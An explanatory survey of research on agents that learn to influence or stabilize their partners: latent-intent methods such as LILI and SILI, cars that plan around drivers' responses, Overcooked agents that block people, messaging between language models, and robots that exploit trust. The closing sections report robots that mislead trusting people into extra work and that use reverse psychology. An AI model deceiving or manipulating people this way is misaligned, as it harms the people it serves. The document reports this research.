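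LILI was not rewarded for keeping its partner steady, so the trap came from the task reward alone. But the version without influence could already predict where the target would be, so LILI's extra reward came from moving the target to a better place, not from making it easier to predict.

A test with two robot arms playing air hockey gave a similar result. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last made a save, and the blocker got a bonus for saves on the left. LILI blocked 91 percent of the last 100 shots, while soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no model of the partner, blocked 44 percent. LILI also drew 41 percent of shots to the left, whereas the striker aimed equally often in all three directions against the version without influence. The striker's script never let it aim at the same place twice in a row, so the most the blocker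 could do was get it to alternate between left and middle.

Agents may also learn about their partners because they can influence them. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) trained agents with memory alongside partners who worked at different speeds. When the agents could affect which subtask a partner did, their internal states contained much more information about the partner's abilities. Agents without this influence encoded less about their partners than agents trained with only one partner.

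### Adding a reward for stability

Learning how a partner moves between strategies takes a lot of data, so Wang and colleagues designed SILI ("Stable Influencing of Latent Intent") to make the partner simpler to learn about. They illustrate the idea with a beach volleyball player who can't tell whether a teammate will go for a ball that lands between them. The player could study the teammate's habits over many matches, or visibly step back every time so that the teammate learns to take the ball.

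SILI keeps LILI's encoder and decoder. From the record of interaction j − 1, the encoder produces a code zⱼ for the partner's strategy in interaction j. The two networks train together to maximize the probability of the states and rewards that the agent then observes,

Σ log p(next state, reward | state, action, previous record),

where the sum runs over all steps of all interactions. The agent's policy receives the two latest codes, zⱼ and zⱼ₋₁, so that it can respond to a change between them.

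The stability reward is minus the distance between these codes:

R_stable = −d(zⱼ, zⱼ₋₁).

If the codes are lists of continuous numbers, d is the straight-line distance. In most of the experiments, the encoder instead sorted strategies into a limited number of categories, and the stability reward was 0 if the category stayed the same and −1 if it changed. This discarded information about how far apart two strategies were, but the continuous distances were noisy and made learning harder in several tasks.

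The agent maximizes a weighted total,

R_total = (1 − β) R_task + β R_stable,

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of stability. The main experiments used β = 0.5. With categories, a switch by the partner then reduces the total at each step by as much as losing one point of task reward.

The agent earns the full stability reward, R_stable, even if its partner keeps the same bad strategy. R_stable does not favor strategies that are good for the task or for the partner, so any such preference has to come from R_task.

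### What the agents learned

Wang and colleagues tested SILI in seven simulated tasks, four of which were versions of the circle chase. In each task, a scripted partner kept its strategy if the agent behaved in a certain way.

| Task | The agent's goal | What keeps the partner's strategy fixed | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Get close to an unseen target | Ending the round outside the circle | The target jumps to the next place |
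| Driving | Pass a slower car without a collision | Moving into the left lane early | The other car cuts into the lane the agent last used |
| Robot reaching | Move an arm to the partner's secret choice of three goals | Ending the round with the arm above a set height | The partner chooses a different goal |
| Speaker-listener | Reach the goal that a speaker names in an unknown code | Passing near the speaker | The speaker may change the code |

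The experiments compared SILI with LILI, plain SAC, an agent rewarded only for stability (β = 1), and an "oracle" that could see the partner's true strategy. In every task, SILI earned roughly as much task reward as the oracle or more, and clearly more than the other agents. In the driving task, only SILI learned to avoid all collisions.

In most of these tasks, every partner strategy was equally good for the agent, so SILI can't have gained its advantage there by moving the partner to a better strategy, the way LILI did in its circle chase. That advantage is good evidence that a steady partner is valuable because it is easier to learn to work with.

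In one version of the circle, the agent started near two places where the target would never stay and farther from the one where it would. The other methods chased the target around the nearby places and never learned to stabilize it. SILI kept it at the distant place, much as the robot that couldn't watch the cook did best by forcing the lower-scoring dish.

The researchers also varied β in the circle with three places. From 0.4 upward, the agent learned to hold the target still, and its task reward was highest between 0.4 and 0.8. Above 0.8, it neglected the task. Below 0.4, the extra reward was too small for the agent to learn to hold the target still, and its task reward was lower, even though a still target would have raised it. The researchers suggest starting with a high β and reducing it, so that the agent first learns to hold its partner still and then learns the best response.

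### When the agent can see the partner's strategy

Stabilizing the partner helped mostly because the agent did not know the partner's strategy. The oracle, which sees where the target is, earned about as much task reward as SILI in the three-place circle and the reaching task without needing to stabilize the partner. It can go directly to the target, so it loses little reward when the target moves. In a version of the circle with infinitely many possible positions, the oracle did learn to keep the target still, but its task reward barely fell when it occasionally let the target move.

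In the speaker-listener task, by contrast, SILI earned far more than the oracle, even though the oracle observed which code the speaker was using and SILI observed only whether the code had changed. The oracle struggled because it still had to learn what each message meant under each code. If there are three goals and three messages, with one message for each goal, there are six possible codes, so the oracle has 18 combinations of code and message to learn, while an agent that holds the speaker to one code has three.

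So an agent that knows its partner's current strategy perfectly may still have an incentive to stabilize it, because the agent may not yet have learned how to respond to every strategy. With enough training, the oracle should catch up, since it could learn all the combinations and would not need the detour past the speaker. But real partners may have far more strategies than an agent has time to learn, in which case the incentive could last.

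SILI learned to hold the code fixed after about 250 interactions. LILI began to do so after about 1,250 but stopped when its task reward fell. The detour reduced the reward immediately, whereas a fixed code would have helped only after LILI had learned what the messages meant. Reinforcement learning of this kind estimates an action's value from the agent's current behavior, so it assigns little value to actions that would help the agent learn faster later. This probably explains why Wang and colleagues had to reward stability directly.

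### Avoiding surprise

A related method, SMiRL, rewards an agent for making its whole environment predictable. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, gave an agent the reward

r = log p(s),

where p(s) is the probability of the new state s according to a model fitted to the states seen so far in the episode. Familiar states therefore earn more than unusual ones.

Avoiding surprise was enough to produce skilled play in some games without any reward for the task. In Tetris, where random pieces pile up unless the player clears them, the agent learned to play almost perfectly and never lost. It also learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom, and simulated humanoids learned not to fall off a pedestal while objects hit them. The method works in environments that are disruptive on their own, since in a quiet one an agent can avoid surprise by doing very little.

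SMiRL's reward depends on how common a state has been, whereas SILI's depends on whether the partner's strategy has just changed. Suppose one cook makes tomato soup for 50 days and then onion soup for 50 days, and another makes the same 100 soups in random order. If SMiRL's model simply counts each soup, starting both counts at one, the total reward is exactly the same for both cooks. SILI would detect one switch for the first cook and about 50 for the second. Wang and colleagues compared consecutive strategies for this reason, and in their tests SMiRL often failed to stabilize the partner consistently.

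Berseth and colleagues found that adding the reward for avoiding surprise to a task reward also sped up learning, most clearly in the harder tasks. An agent with such a reward might make a person more predictable, but it might also just avoid them. In one maze, an agent that also got a bonus for exploring learned to put up with unfamiliar hallways to reach a room its pursuers couldn't enter.

### Scripted partners and real people

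All of SILI's partners followed scripts, and the researchers designed each script so that some behavior by the agent would keep the partner from changing. The experiments show that an agent can find such a behavior when it is rewarded for doing so. No people took part, so the experiments don't show whether an agent could keep a person from changing in the same way.

Later tests suggest that scripted partners made the problem too easy. In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022), the partner's way of reacting also had a 1 percent chance of changing after each interaction. For instance, a target that had been moving away from the agent might start ignoring it. SILI and LILI then did little better than plain SAC, and in one version of the circle they did no better than a robot that always went to the center. Both methods assume the partner changes by a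 fixed rule, so they fail when the rule itself changes. A new method, RILI, which also learns a code for the partner's current rule, came close to the oracle.

Parekh and Losey then had 22 people play tag against LILI and RILI, for 15,000 total rounds with each. RILI caught them 37 percent more often. Toward the end, it also got them to hide more often than LILI did in the half of the circle nearer its starting point. The researchers left SILI out, partly because it had done worse than LILI with simulated humans and partly because the game required players to keep changing their hiding places.

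People can also be predictable without an agent's influence. In early trials of the tag game, participants always fled to the point directly opposite the pursuer. The researchers had to limit how far they could move in each round to get more varied behavior.

Even successful influence may not last, because an agent's attempt to keep someone's behavior steady can give them a new reason to change it. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, found that existing methods changed people's behavior in the first few interactions, but people then adapted to avoid or ignore the robot. Their own method keeps estimating how the person adapts, and it maintained its influence better over more than 25 interactions with a drone or a simulated car.

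### Messages between language models

*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026) tested whether messages make language models' behavior steadier. Pairs of small models played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In some games, the models exchanged a one-sentence, non-binding message before each round. The average cooperation rate usually changed more smoothly over the rounds in these games. However, an average can be smooth even if every model keeps switching between cooperating and defecting, as long as they don't all switch in the same direction at once.

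A larger study, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), followed individual players through about 19,200 games with four open-weight models. It used four types of game and six descriptions of the situation, such as business or international relations. Players changed their action between consecutive rounds 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and increased it in five. Nobody trained or rewarded the models for steadying their partners, so this is an effect of communication and not evidence of an incentive.

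Much of the drop came from two models, Qwen and Granite, that almost always alternated between the two actions when they had no messages. Among Qwen players, 91.5 percent switched after every round. A player that does this is as unstable as possible, but anyone who remembers its last move can predict its next one. For these players, messages increased stability but did not necessarily make the next action easier to guess.

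To find out what a message changes, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and measured the probability that a model would choose action A in each round. If this probability is p in one round and q in the next, the chance that two independent draws give different actions is

E = (q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

The squared term is *drift*, the change in the model's policy between rounds, and the other terms are *action uncertainty*, the randomness within each round. A model that tosses a fair coin every time has an E of 0.5, which comes entirely from uncertainty. If the model is instead certain to choose A in one round and B in the next, E is 1 and is all due to drift. SILI's stability reward targets something like drift, but an agent that has to guess its partner's next move also benefits from lower uncertainty.

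For Qwen, the partner's latest message reduced E by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Lower uncertainty accounted for 8.7 of those points and lower drift for 4.2. Unrelated sentences, such as one about the color of the sky, lowered uncertainty by 6.4 points but drift by only about 1. Almost any text made Qwen more decisive, but the partner's actual message did more to keep its policy steady. When the researchers labeled the unrelated sentences as a message from the partner, all four models became more likely to switch.

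The other models responded differently. The partner's message helped Falcon about as much as unrelated text did. In Gemma and Granite, the partner's message lowered uncertainty but increased drift, so the total hardly changed or rose slightly. Granite's large drop in switching during real games therefore probably depended on earlier messages and how play had developed, as well as the latest message.

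Players also earned 0.4 to 1.0 more points per round on average when they could send messages, depending on the game. But messages also led them to choose A more often, and in all four games players earn more when both choose A than when both choose B. So the higher payoffs don't show how much steadiness alone helped.

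## Cars that plan around their effect on other drivers

A self-driving car's human partner is the driver of the vehicle next to it. The two have different goals and can't discuss a plan, but the car's reward depends on what the driver does. Traditional planners treat the other vehicle as a moving obstacle, predicting where it will go and keeping the car out of its way. The prediction ignores the car's own actions, so the planner can't plan to use a gap that would open only if the driver braked, and the car waits. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, call this driving "defensive and opaque". Their planner predicts how the driver will respond to each action the car might take.

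Suppose a car needs to change lanes and can merge either ahead of another driver or behind them. Merging behind is worth 4 points. Merging ahead is worth 10 points if the driver brakes, and −50 if the driver keeps going and the cars nearly collide. The car's planner merges behind if it predicts that the driver will hold their speed. If it predicts that the driver will brake in response, it merges ahead, which earns 6 more points if the driver does brake.

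### Planning through the driver's reply

Let x₀ be the current positions and speeds of both vehicles, u_R the steering and acceleration that the car plans for the next few steps, and u_H the same for the driver. The planner assumes that the driver will choose

u_H\*(x₀, u_R) = the u_H that maximizes R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H),

where R_H is the driver's reward. The car then chooses

u_R\* = the u_R that maximizes R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H\*(x₀, u_R)),

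where R_R is the car's own reward. One optimization sits inside the other, because the planner has to solve the driver's problem to evaluate any plan for the car. This is the leader-follower game from the kitchen, except that the car and the driver have separate rewards instead of a joint one.

The driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other vehicles. The researchers recorded people driving in a simulator and used *inverse reinforcement learning* to estimate the weights that best explained the recorded behavior.

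To improve a plan, the car follows the slope of its reward:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H\*/∂u_R).

A planner that treats the driver as an obstacle uses only the first term. The product after it is what the car gains by changing the driver's behavior. It is zero if the driver's actions don't affect the car's reward or if the driver doesn't react to the car.

There is no ready formula for the driver's reply, but at the driver's best reply the slope of R_H is zero, and it must stay zero as the car's plan changes. This gives

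∂u_H\*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R.

For example, let v be the driver's speed in meters per second and a the fraction of the driver's lane that the car occupies. If R_H = −(v − 30)² − 20av, the formula gives a slope of −10, so the driver slows by 1 meter per second for each additional tenth of the lane the car occupies.

Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, sets out the assumptions behind this method. The full problem is a game in which neither the car nor the driver knows the other's reward. No known method could solve it for continuous steering and braking, and people don't seem to solve such games either. The planner instead assumes that one fixed reward describes every driver. It also assumes that the driver can work out the car's short-term plan, chooses the best response to it, and never tries to influence the car. The planner models a single driver, considers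 only that driver's most likely response, and uses the exact positions of both vehicles. The car carries out the first step of its plan and then plans again. Sadigh expects the model to fail in adversarial situations, such as when a driver speeds up to scare off a merging car.

Under these assumptions, the driver's response is perfectly predictable given the car's plan, so the planner's only incentive is to make drivers compliant.

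### Merging ahead, blocking and backing up

The planner produced three maneuvers that nobody had programmed. On a highway, the car moved in front of a driver in the next lane to make the driver brake. When the driver was behind it, the car straddled two lanes so that the driver would use the third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly so that the driver would go first.

Merging ahead takes away the driver's option of continuing in the same lane at the same speed, and blocking two lanes leaves only one clear way past. Backing up removes no options, since the driver can still wait, and it makes going first safer. A real driver may read the movement as a signal, like a wave of the hand, but the planner does not model communication. The modeled driver already knows the car's plan and goes first only because the way is clear.

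Sadigh tested the maneuvers on ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator. In the control condition, the car's reward favored going fast and avoiding collisions. In the experimental condition, the designers added a term for the effect they wanted the car to have on the driver. To slow the driver down, for instance, they subtracted the square of the driver's speed from the car's reward.

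| Scenario | Effect the designers wanted | Result compared with the control condition |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, adjacent lanes | The driver slows down | Lower squared speed (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001) |
| Highway, car ahead of the driver | The driver moves left, or right | Further left (p < 0.0001) or further right (p < 0.001) |
| Intersection | The driver crosses first | More drivers crossed first (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001) |

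The drivers moved in the intended direction each time, though not exactly as the model had predicted. The test statistics are large, but they come from repeated measurements of only ten people.

The experiment shows that a car can change what drivers do when it is rewarded for doing so. It is weaker evidence of an incentive in the sense used so far, because slowing the driver was part of the car's goal and not a means to something else. A better test is a car that is rewarded only for its own trip, and influence can arise there too. Sadigh and colleagues report that their planner also merges in front of people when this gets the car to its own goal faster. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, likewise found that a car using the driver model was more efficient than one that treated the driver as a moving obstacle.

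### Probing a driver to learn their style

Planning for only the most likely response is risky when drivers differ. Suppose 30 percent of drivers are looking at their phones and won't brake. Merging ahead then earns an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8 points, but the planner would still merge ahead because braking is the most likely response. Merging ahead beats merging behind, which earns 4 points, only if fewer than 10 percent of drivers fail to brake. If the car could detect whether a driver was attentive, it would merge ahead of attentive drivers and behind the others, earning an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 points.

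Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, therefore let the car test the driver. The car keeps a belief b(φ), the probability that the driver has style φ, such as attentive or distracted. After each action by the driver, it multiplies the probability of each style by how likely that style made the action, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The car's reward is

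H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ r_goal,

where H is the entropy of the belief, r_goal is the ordinary driving reward and λ sets its weight. The car therefore earns reward for becoming more certain about the driver's style, but it still has a reason to avoid a crash.

Suppose the car starts with even odds that the driver is attentive, and nudges toward the driver's lane. An attentive driver brakes 90 percent of the time and a distracted one 20 percent. If the driver brakes, the probability that the driver is attentive rises to about 82 percent, and otherwise it falls to about 11 percent. On average, the nudge removes about 0.4 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. If the car had stayed in its lane and both kinds of driver had behaved the same way, it would have learned nothing.

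While probing, the car looks for actions that make different drivers behave as differently as possible, which is close to the opposite of making people predictable. A maneuver that made everyone brake would have a predictable result, but it would not help the car tell drivers apart. Before the nudge, the car gives the driver a 55 percent chance of braking, so it can hardly predict the response.

In a simulator study, eight people aged 21 to 26 drove both attentively and while playing a game on a phone. An autonomous car nudged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched into an intersection. In both kinds of driving, it judged whether they were attentive more accurately than when it only watched. When people were distracted, the car then returned to its own lane, braked less, or backed up at the intersection to make room.

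A probe can even give the driver more options. In one simulation, the car slowed down and moved aside to find out whether a driver next to it meant to merge into its lane. The driver completed the merge sooner, although the car was not rewarded for helping.

Other probes are risky. Sadigh and colleagues found that a reward that balanced safety against reaching a goal did not always keep the car from getting dangerously close to the other vehicle, or even colliding with it. They did not test whether people accept being probed. They also assumed that a driver's style stays fixed, though they noted that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when probed, in which case probing would change the style it was meant to measure.

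### When a blocked driver seems content

A car that only observes a driver can also mistake its own effect on the driver for the driver's preference. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) simulated a driver who wanted to travel at 25 meters per second but was following an autonomous car at 20. After 50 seconds, a version of the car that only observed estimated the driver's preferred speed at 19.9 meters per second, which was close to the speed the car had imposed.

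The probing method starts by assigning equal probability to 30 candidate values for what the driver wants. The car then alternates between five seconds of watching and five seconds of probing, in which it takes the actions predicted to change those probabilities the most. This car estimated the driver's preferred speed at 23.6 meters per second.

The car then used what it had learned to influence the driver's choice of lane. Its designers had set a rule that anyone who seemed to prefer a speed above 23 meters per second belonged in the faster lane. The car waited for a wide gap in that lane, then slowed down to block the driver. The driver changed lanes and ended up going about 20 percent faster, which was closer to their preferred speed.

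In another scenario, the car used similar knowledge to make room for a human driver. Both vehicles had to leave a lane that was about to end, and the gaps in the next lane were too small for the driver. The probing car estimated that the driver wanted about 48 meters of space, while the watching car estimated 109. The average on a real US highway at that speed was about 42. The probing car could therefore open a smaller gap, and the surrounding traffic had to brake and accelerate about 38 percent less.

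All of these drivers were simulated, and each followed a fixed formula. The results show that probing can correct a false impression of a driver when the car already has roughly the right kind of model. The experiments didn't test how a real driver would react to a car that kept slowing down in front of them.

### Sorting the traffic on a whole road

In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) applied the same planner to many cars at once. Autonomous cars can follow each other closely in a line called a *platoon*, but they need a longer gap behind a human driver. More vehicles therefore fit on the road when more of the autonomous cars travel directly behind one another.

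Let α be the share of autonomous cars in a lane, L the length of a car, h the normal gap and h′ the shorter gap between two autonomous cars. If the cars arrive in random order, each takes up an average of

L + α²h′ + (1 − α²)h,

because the shorter gap requires two autonomous cars in a row. If all the autonomous cars are together, the average falls to L + αh′ + (1 − α)h. Suppose half the cars are autonomous, each car is 4 meters long, and the gaps are 30 and 11 meters. A kilometer of lane then holds about 34 cars in random order and about 41 in the best order. Lazar and colleagues calculate that the gain can't exceed about 20 percent with these distances, whatever the share of autonomous cars. Under a standard traffic formula, that would still halve the delay due to congestion.

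To get there, the autonomous cars first move to their assigned lanes, counting on the drivers behind them to slow down. In lanes meant only for autonomous cars, they then slow down in front of human drivers so that those drivers move to the right. Finally, they form platoons in any lane that still has both kinds of car. This last step accounts for only part of the total gain. On a two-lane road with the same distances, reordering cars within lanes adds at most about 9 percent by the researchers' formula, once each lane has the best mix of cars.

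The researchers simulated 20 vehicles on two lanes. In most runs, capacity was between the values they had calculated for random order and for the best order. Each autonomous car planned for its effect on only one driver, and the simulated drivers followed a reward learned from people. The simulation did not test what happens when real drivers resist moving over or move back later.

Human drivers reduce road capacity when they separate the autonomous cars, so the cars need them to comply with a lane plan. The drivers end up more orderly, but the system was solving a problem of position rather than unpredictability, since even a perfectly predictable driver in the wrong place would reduce capacity.

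Cars can also influence traffic without blocking anyone. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes simulations in which some autonomous cars took slower routes to reduce crowding on the faster ones. The average delay was about a quarter of the delay in the worst case where everyone chose selfishly. Human drivers could still take any road, and the autonomous cars changed only how crowded each one was.

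### From these cases to a general incentive

The incentive to influence drivers extends beyond these examples because designers don't have to reward a particular effect. If the car's reward depends on another driver's actions and that driver reacts to the car, the car has a reason to change those actions. A penalty for collisions is enough to make the reward depend on them. The slope of the reward points toward whichever response earns the car more, which may be braking, speeding up or going first.

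An incentive to make drivers predictable also requires uncertainty about them. In the merging example with 30 percent distracted drivers, suppose the car could also slow the whole lane gradually from far ahead, so that even a distracted driver had time to react. If this earned 6 points with any driver, it would beat merging behind, which earns 4. Probing first and then choosing would earn 8.2 points, minus any points lost by probing. The car should probe if that loses less than 2.2 points, and otherwise slow everyone down. The simulator studies measured speed, position, crossing order and the accuracy of the car's beliefs. They did not test whether a car would choose to make drivers more alike because it couldn't tell them apart.

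The benefit of influence also depends on how well the driver model fits real people. Autonomous Vehicle International reported on a planner by Wilko Schwarting and colleagues that estimates how selfish or altruistic each driver is. Including this estimate reduced prediction errors by 25 percent in 92 merges by human drivers, and merging drivers were more competitive than others. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points to local customs about following distance, merging and right of way. Norms may therefore differ between places, so a nudge that makes drivers yield in one city might make them close the gap in another.

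Later planners relax some of the original assumptions. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) allows for drivers who don't always choose the best reply and who influence the car in return. Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018) question the car's objective and propose a planner that also counts the inconvenience it causes other drivers.

In 2020, Sadigh wrote that the autonomous driving industry usually overlooked cars' influence on other drivers and treated people as moving obstacles. Sadigh described cars that plan for this influence as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. But the simulator studies don't show whether assertive driving would keep working on public roads, where the same people may meet the same cars every day. Sagheb and colleagues found that people learned to avoid or ignore robots that had influenced them at first. Similarly,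 a driver who learns that the car will return to its lane if nobody brakes has a reason to stop braking.

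## Collaborative agents that prompt, block or manage trust

The driving planners assume that people respond to the car as well as they can. But in a shared task, an agent often has more to gain when its partner is making a mistake. Hong and colleagues studied this situation in the game Overcooked. Their agent had to get real people to play differently, and learned how to do so from recordings of other people playing together.

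Researchers call this *offline reinforcement learning*. The learner gets a fixed set of records, each with a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation, and can't try out actions itself. Hong and colleagues chose this method because experimenting on people can be unsafe, and a simulator would have to reproduce all the biases that make people play badly.

### Stitching fragments of play together

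The agent learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward to come if it takes action a in situation s. Training pulls each estimate toward

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the agent's next action. Value therefore spreads backward from a reward to the situations that can lead to it, even if those situations come from different recordings.

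Suppose one recording shows a player picking up a plate by mistake and putting it down on a counter. In another, a player notices a nearby plate, abandons what they were doing and serves a soup, earning 40 points ten steps later. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, a plate near the partner is then worth about 36 points. Putting one there is worth nearly as much, although the player who did so in the first recording gained nothing from it. A program that only copied the recordings would put plates down about as often as people did, and for no particular purpose.

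With this method, the learner may overrate an action that nobody took, since no record contradicts the estimate. Hong and colleagues used a version called conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimates for actions missing from the data. The agent can then recombine what people did, but it has little reason to rely on actions that no one took.

For their first experiment, the researchers recorded 20 games of 1,200 timesteps in which pairs of people played for the usual score. In five more games, one player also earned a small bonus for moving ingredients onto counters, without the other player knowing. The researchers then changed the task so that a soup counted double if the human partner delivered it, in Asymmetric Advantages, or if it contained only tomatoes, in Forced Coordination. They recalculated the rewards in the recordings to match, but the recorded players had never pursued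 these goals or steered anyone toward them.

Ten people then played with the trained agents, completing 30 games of 400 timesteps with each method on each layout. One rival method copied the play in all the recordings, and another copied only the ten best. A third, Fictitious Co-Play, had the advantage of practicing in a simulator with varied artificial partners. The offline agent earned more on average than all three on both the original and the changed tasks. Its lead over the copying methods was larger on the changed tasks.

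In one game, the agent put a plate on the counter next to the person and went to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The person dropped their onion and served the soup that was ready. The researchers found the separate parts of this exchange in the recordings, but never the full sequence.

### Inferring the partner's strategy

The second experiment used two layouts where players can block each other, Open Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit. Blocking is useful only if the agent can predict where its partner is heading, so Hong and colleagues gave the agent an encoder like LILI's. The encoder turns the last four situations into a code that helps predict the partner's next action, and the agent uses this code when it estimates Q.

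LILI assumed that the partner's strategy could change only between rounds, but here it can change during a game. Training discourages sudden jumps in the encoder's output between timesteps, so the encoder represents the partner's strategy as changing gradually.

The researchers recorded another 20 games of 1,200 timesteps on each layout. They told one player that tomato-only soups counted double, and told the other player only that they were missing some information. This gave the informed players a reason to try to influence their partners, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can find a method that nobody tried. The same ten people did the evaluation, again with 30 games per condition.

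The agent that used the inferred strategy earned the most reward. The second best was an agent that received the recent history of the game but had no separate model of its partner. Both did much better than a copying program and an offline agent that saw only the current situation. An offline version of LILI also did much worse than the top agent.

A plate on the counter makes one action easier without making the others harder, so a person who ignores it loses nothing, and the agent can leave it there and do other work. Blocking forces the person to wait or go elsewhere and takes up the agent's time. If blocking makes the pair lose one onion soup, worth 20 points, replacing a later onion soup with a tomato soup only makes up for the loss. The agent gains if the person keeps fetching tomatoes after the way to the onions is clear, so blocking earns the most reward when it changes the person's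 habits.

### Did the people change?

Hong and colleagues tested whether the successful agent scored more with people simply because it was better at cooking. They paired each agent with the scripted partner who always fetched onions. All the agents earned about the same with this partner, whose behavior couldn't change, so the successful agent's lead with people must have depended on how the people behaved.

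Two explanations remain. The agent may have changed what people did, or it may have recognized their varying plans and adapted to them. The script always followed the same plan, so the agent had no variation to recognize. A better control would have been a partner who switched between onions and tomatoes on a schedule, regardless of what the agent did.

The researchers also found that people and the agent earned much more in the last 100 timesteps than in the first 100. Some of this increase would happen without any influence, because the players start with empty pots and can't deliver anything until the first soup is ready. The games in which a person drops an onion or gives up on reaching the onions are more direct evidence of influence, but they are single examples.

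The experiments measured reward but not how varied or predictable people became, and reward can rise without a gain in predictability. If one person chooses tomatoes half the time at first and 90 percent of the time by the end, the uncertainty about their next ingredient falls from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits. If another person goes from 90 percent onions to 90 percent tomatoes, the reward also rises, but the uncertainty is about 0.47 bits both before and after. The encoder's training already involved predicting the person's next action, so the researchers could have compared how accurate its predictions were early and late in each game. Unlike SILI's designers, they did not reward the agent for keeping its partner steady, so any gain in predictability would have been a by-product of maximizing the score.

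### A robot that exploits trust

Plates and blockades change what a person can easily do, but a robot can also change what the person believes about it. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) consider a robot and a person setting a table. Both want more plates on the table, but each would rather have the other carry them, so their rewards partly conflict.

A robot and a person have two turns to bring plates to a table, and on each turn one of them can bring up to two. At the end, each gets 1 point for every plate on the table. Whoever carries u plates in one turn loses θu² points, where θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The person doesn't know the robot's θ but is fairly confident that it is low. The robot's best plan depends on which of four models of the person it uses.

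| The robot's model of the person | Robot brings | Person brings | Robot's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already knows the robot's θ | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Will believe whatever θ suits the robot | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Rational, and aware that the robot may mislead | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting, and assumes the robot never misleads | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

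If θ were below 1/3, a straightforward robot would bring a second plate on each turn, because that plate adds 1 point and subtracts an extra 3θ. When the robot brings only one, a trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and fetches two plates to help. Compared with the straightforward plan, the robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table has three plates instead of four.

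A rational person isn't convinced by the single plate, because they know that a robot with a low θ might bring just one to mislead them. But a rational person who starts out thinking that any θ between 0 and 1.5 is equally likely still ends up carrying two plates.

In the trusting model, the robot can calculate the person's next action from the state of the task, the person's θ and their current belief about the robot. Like the planners for cars, it therefore has an incentive only to make the person comply, here by changing what they believe.

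The same model can make a robot more communicative. In a simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table toward a goal, and the person at first greatly underestimated how heavily the robot's objective penalized effort. The robot that assumed trust began by pulling the table away from the goal. The person inferred that the penalty was high and took over most of the work. Both did better on their objectives than when the robot used either of the first two models. When the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, however, pulling the table away wasted effort, and the robot could do worse than with the simpler models.

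Losey and Sadigh then asked ten volunteers to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot's help, in five trials with each of two robot strategies. In the first, the robot always pushed toward balance. In the second, it deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start, because its goals also included getting the person more involved. People controlled the pendulum for more of the time under the second strategy (p < 0.001), but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time (p < 0.05).

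The volunteers were about equally confident that they understood the two robots. But their agreement that the robot was trying to keep the pendulum upright, rated on a seven-point scale, fell from 5.60 with the first robot to 3.45 with the second, misleading one, even though the second did have that goal. Their ratings of how much they had adapted over time rose from 3.75 to 5.1. They said the misleading robot made them more active and less settled in their strategy. Losey and Sadigh suggest that such robots could be useful in rehabilitation, where too much help can leave a patient passive.

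### A robot that lowers trust on purpose

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that can gain from being distrusted. The robot and a person search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site and recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear before going in. With the weights in the simulation, the combined cost of injury and lost time is:

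| | Wears gear | Doesn't wear gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

The gear is therefore worth wearing when the chance of a threat is above about 47 percent.

The person's average trust is α/(α + β). Advice that turns out to be right adds 10 to α, and advice that turns out to be wrong adds 20 to β, since failures affect trust more than successes do. The person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust. Guo and colleagues compare two models of what the person does otherwise. In the "disuse" model, the person relies on their own judgment. In the "reverse psychology" model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

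If the robot can use reverse psychology, a trust level of 0.1 is as useful to it as 0.9. In either case, it can get the person to do what it thinks best 90 percent of the time, by giving sincere advice to a trusting person and the opposite advice to a distrustful one. At 0.5, the person is as likely to reject the advice as to follow it. The value of trust to the robot is therefore lowest near the middle and rises in both directions, like the value of the cook's probabilities in the dish example. This gives the robot an incentive to make the person's response to advice more predictable, whether the person tends to follow the advice or do the opposite.

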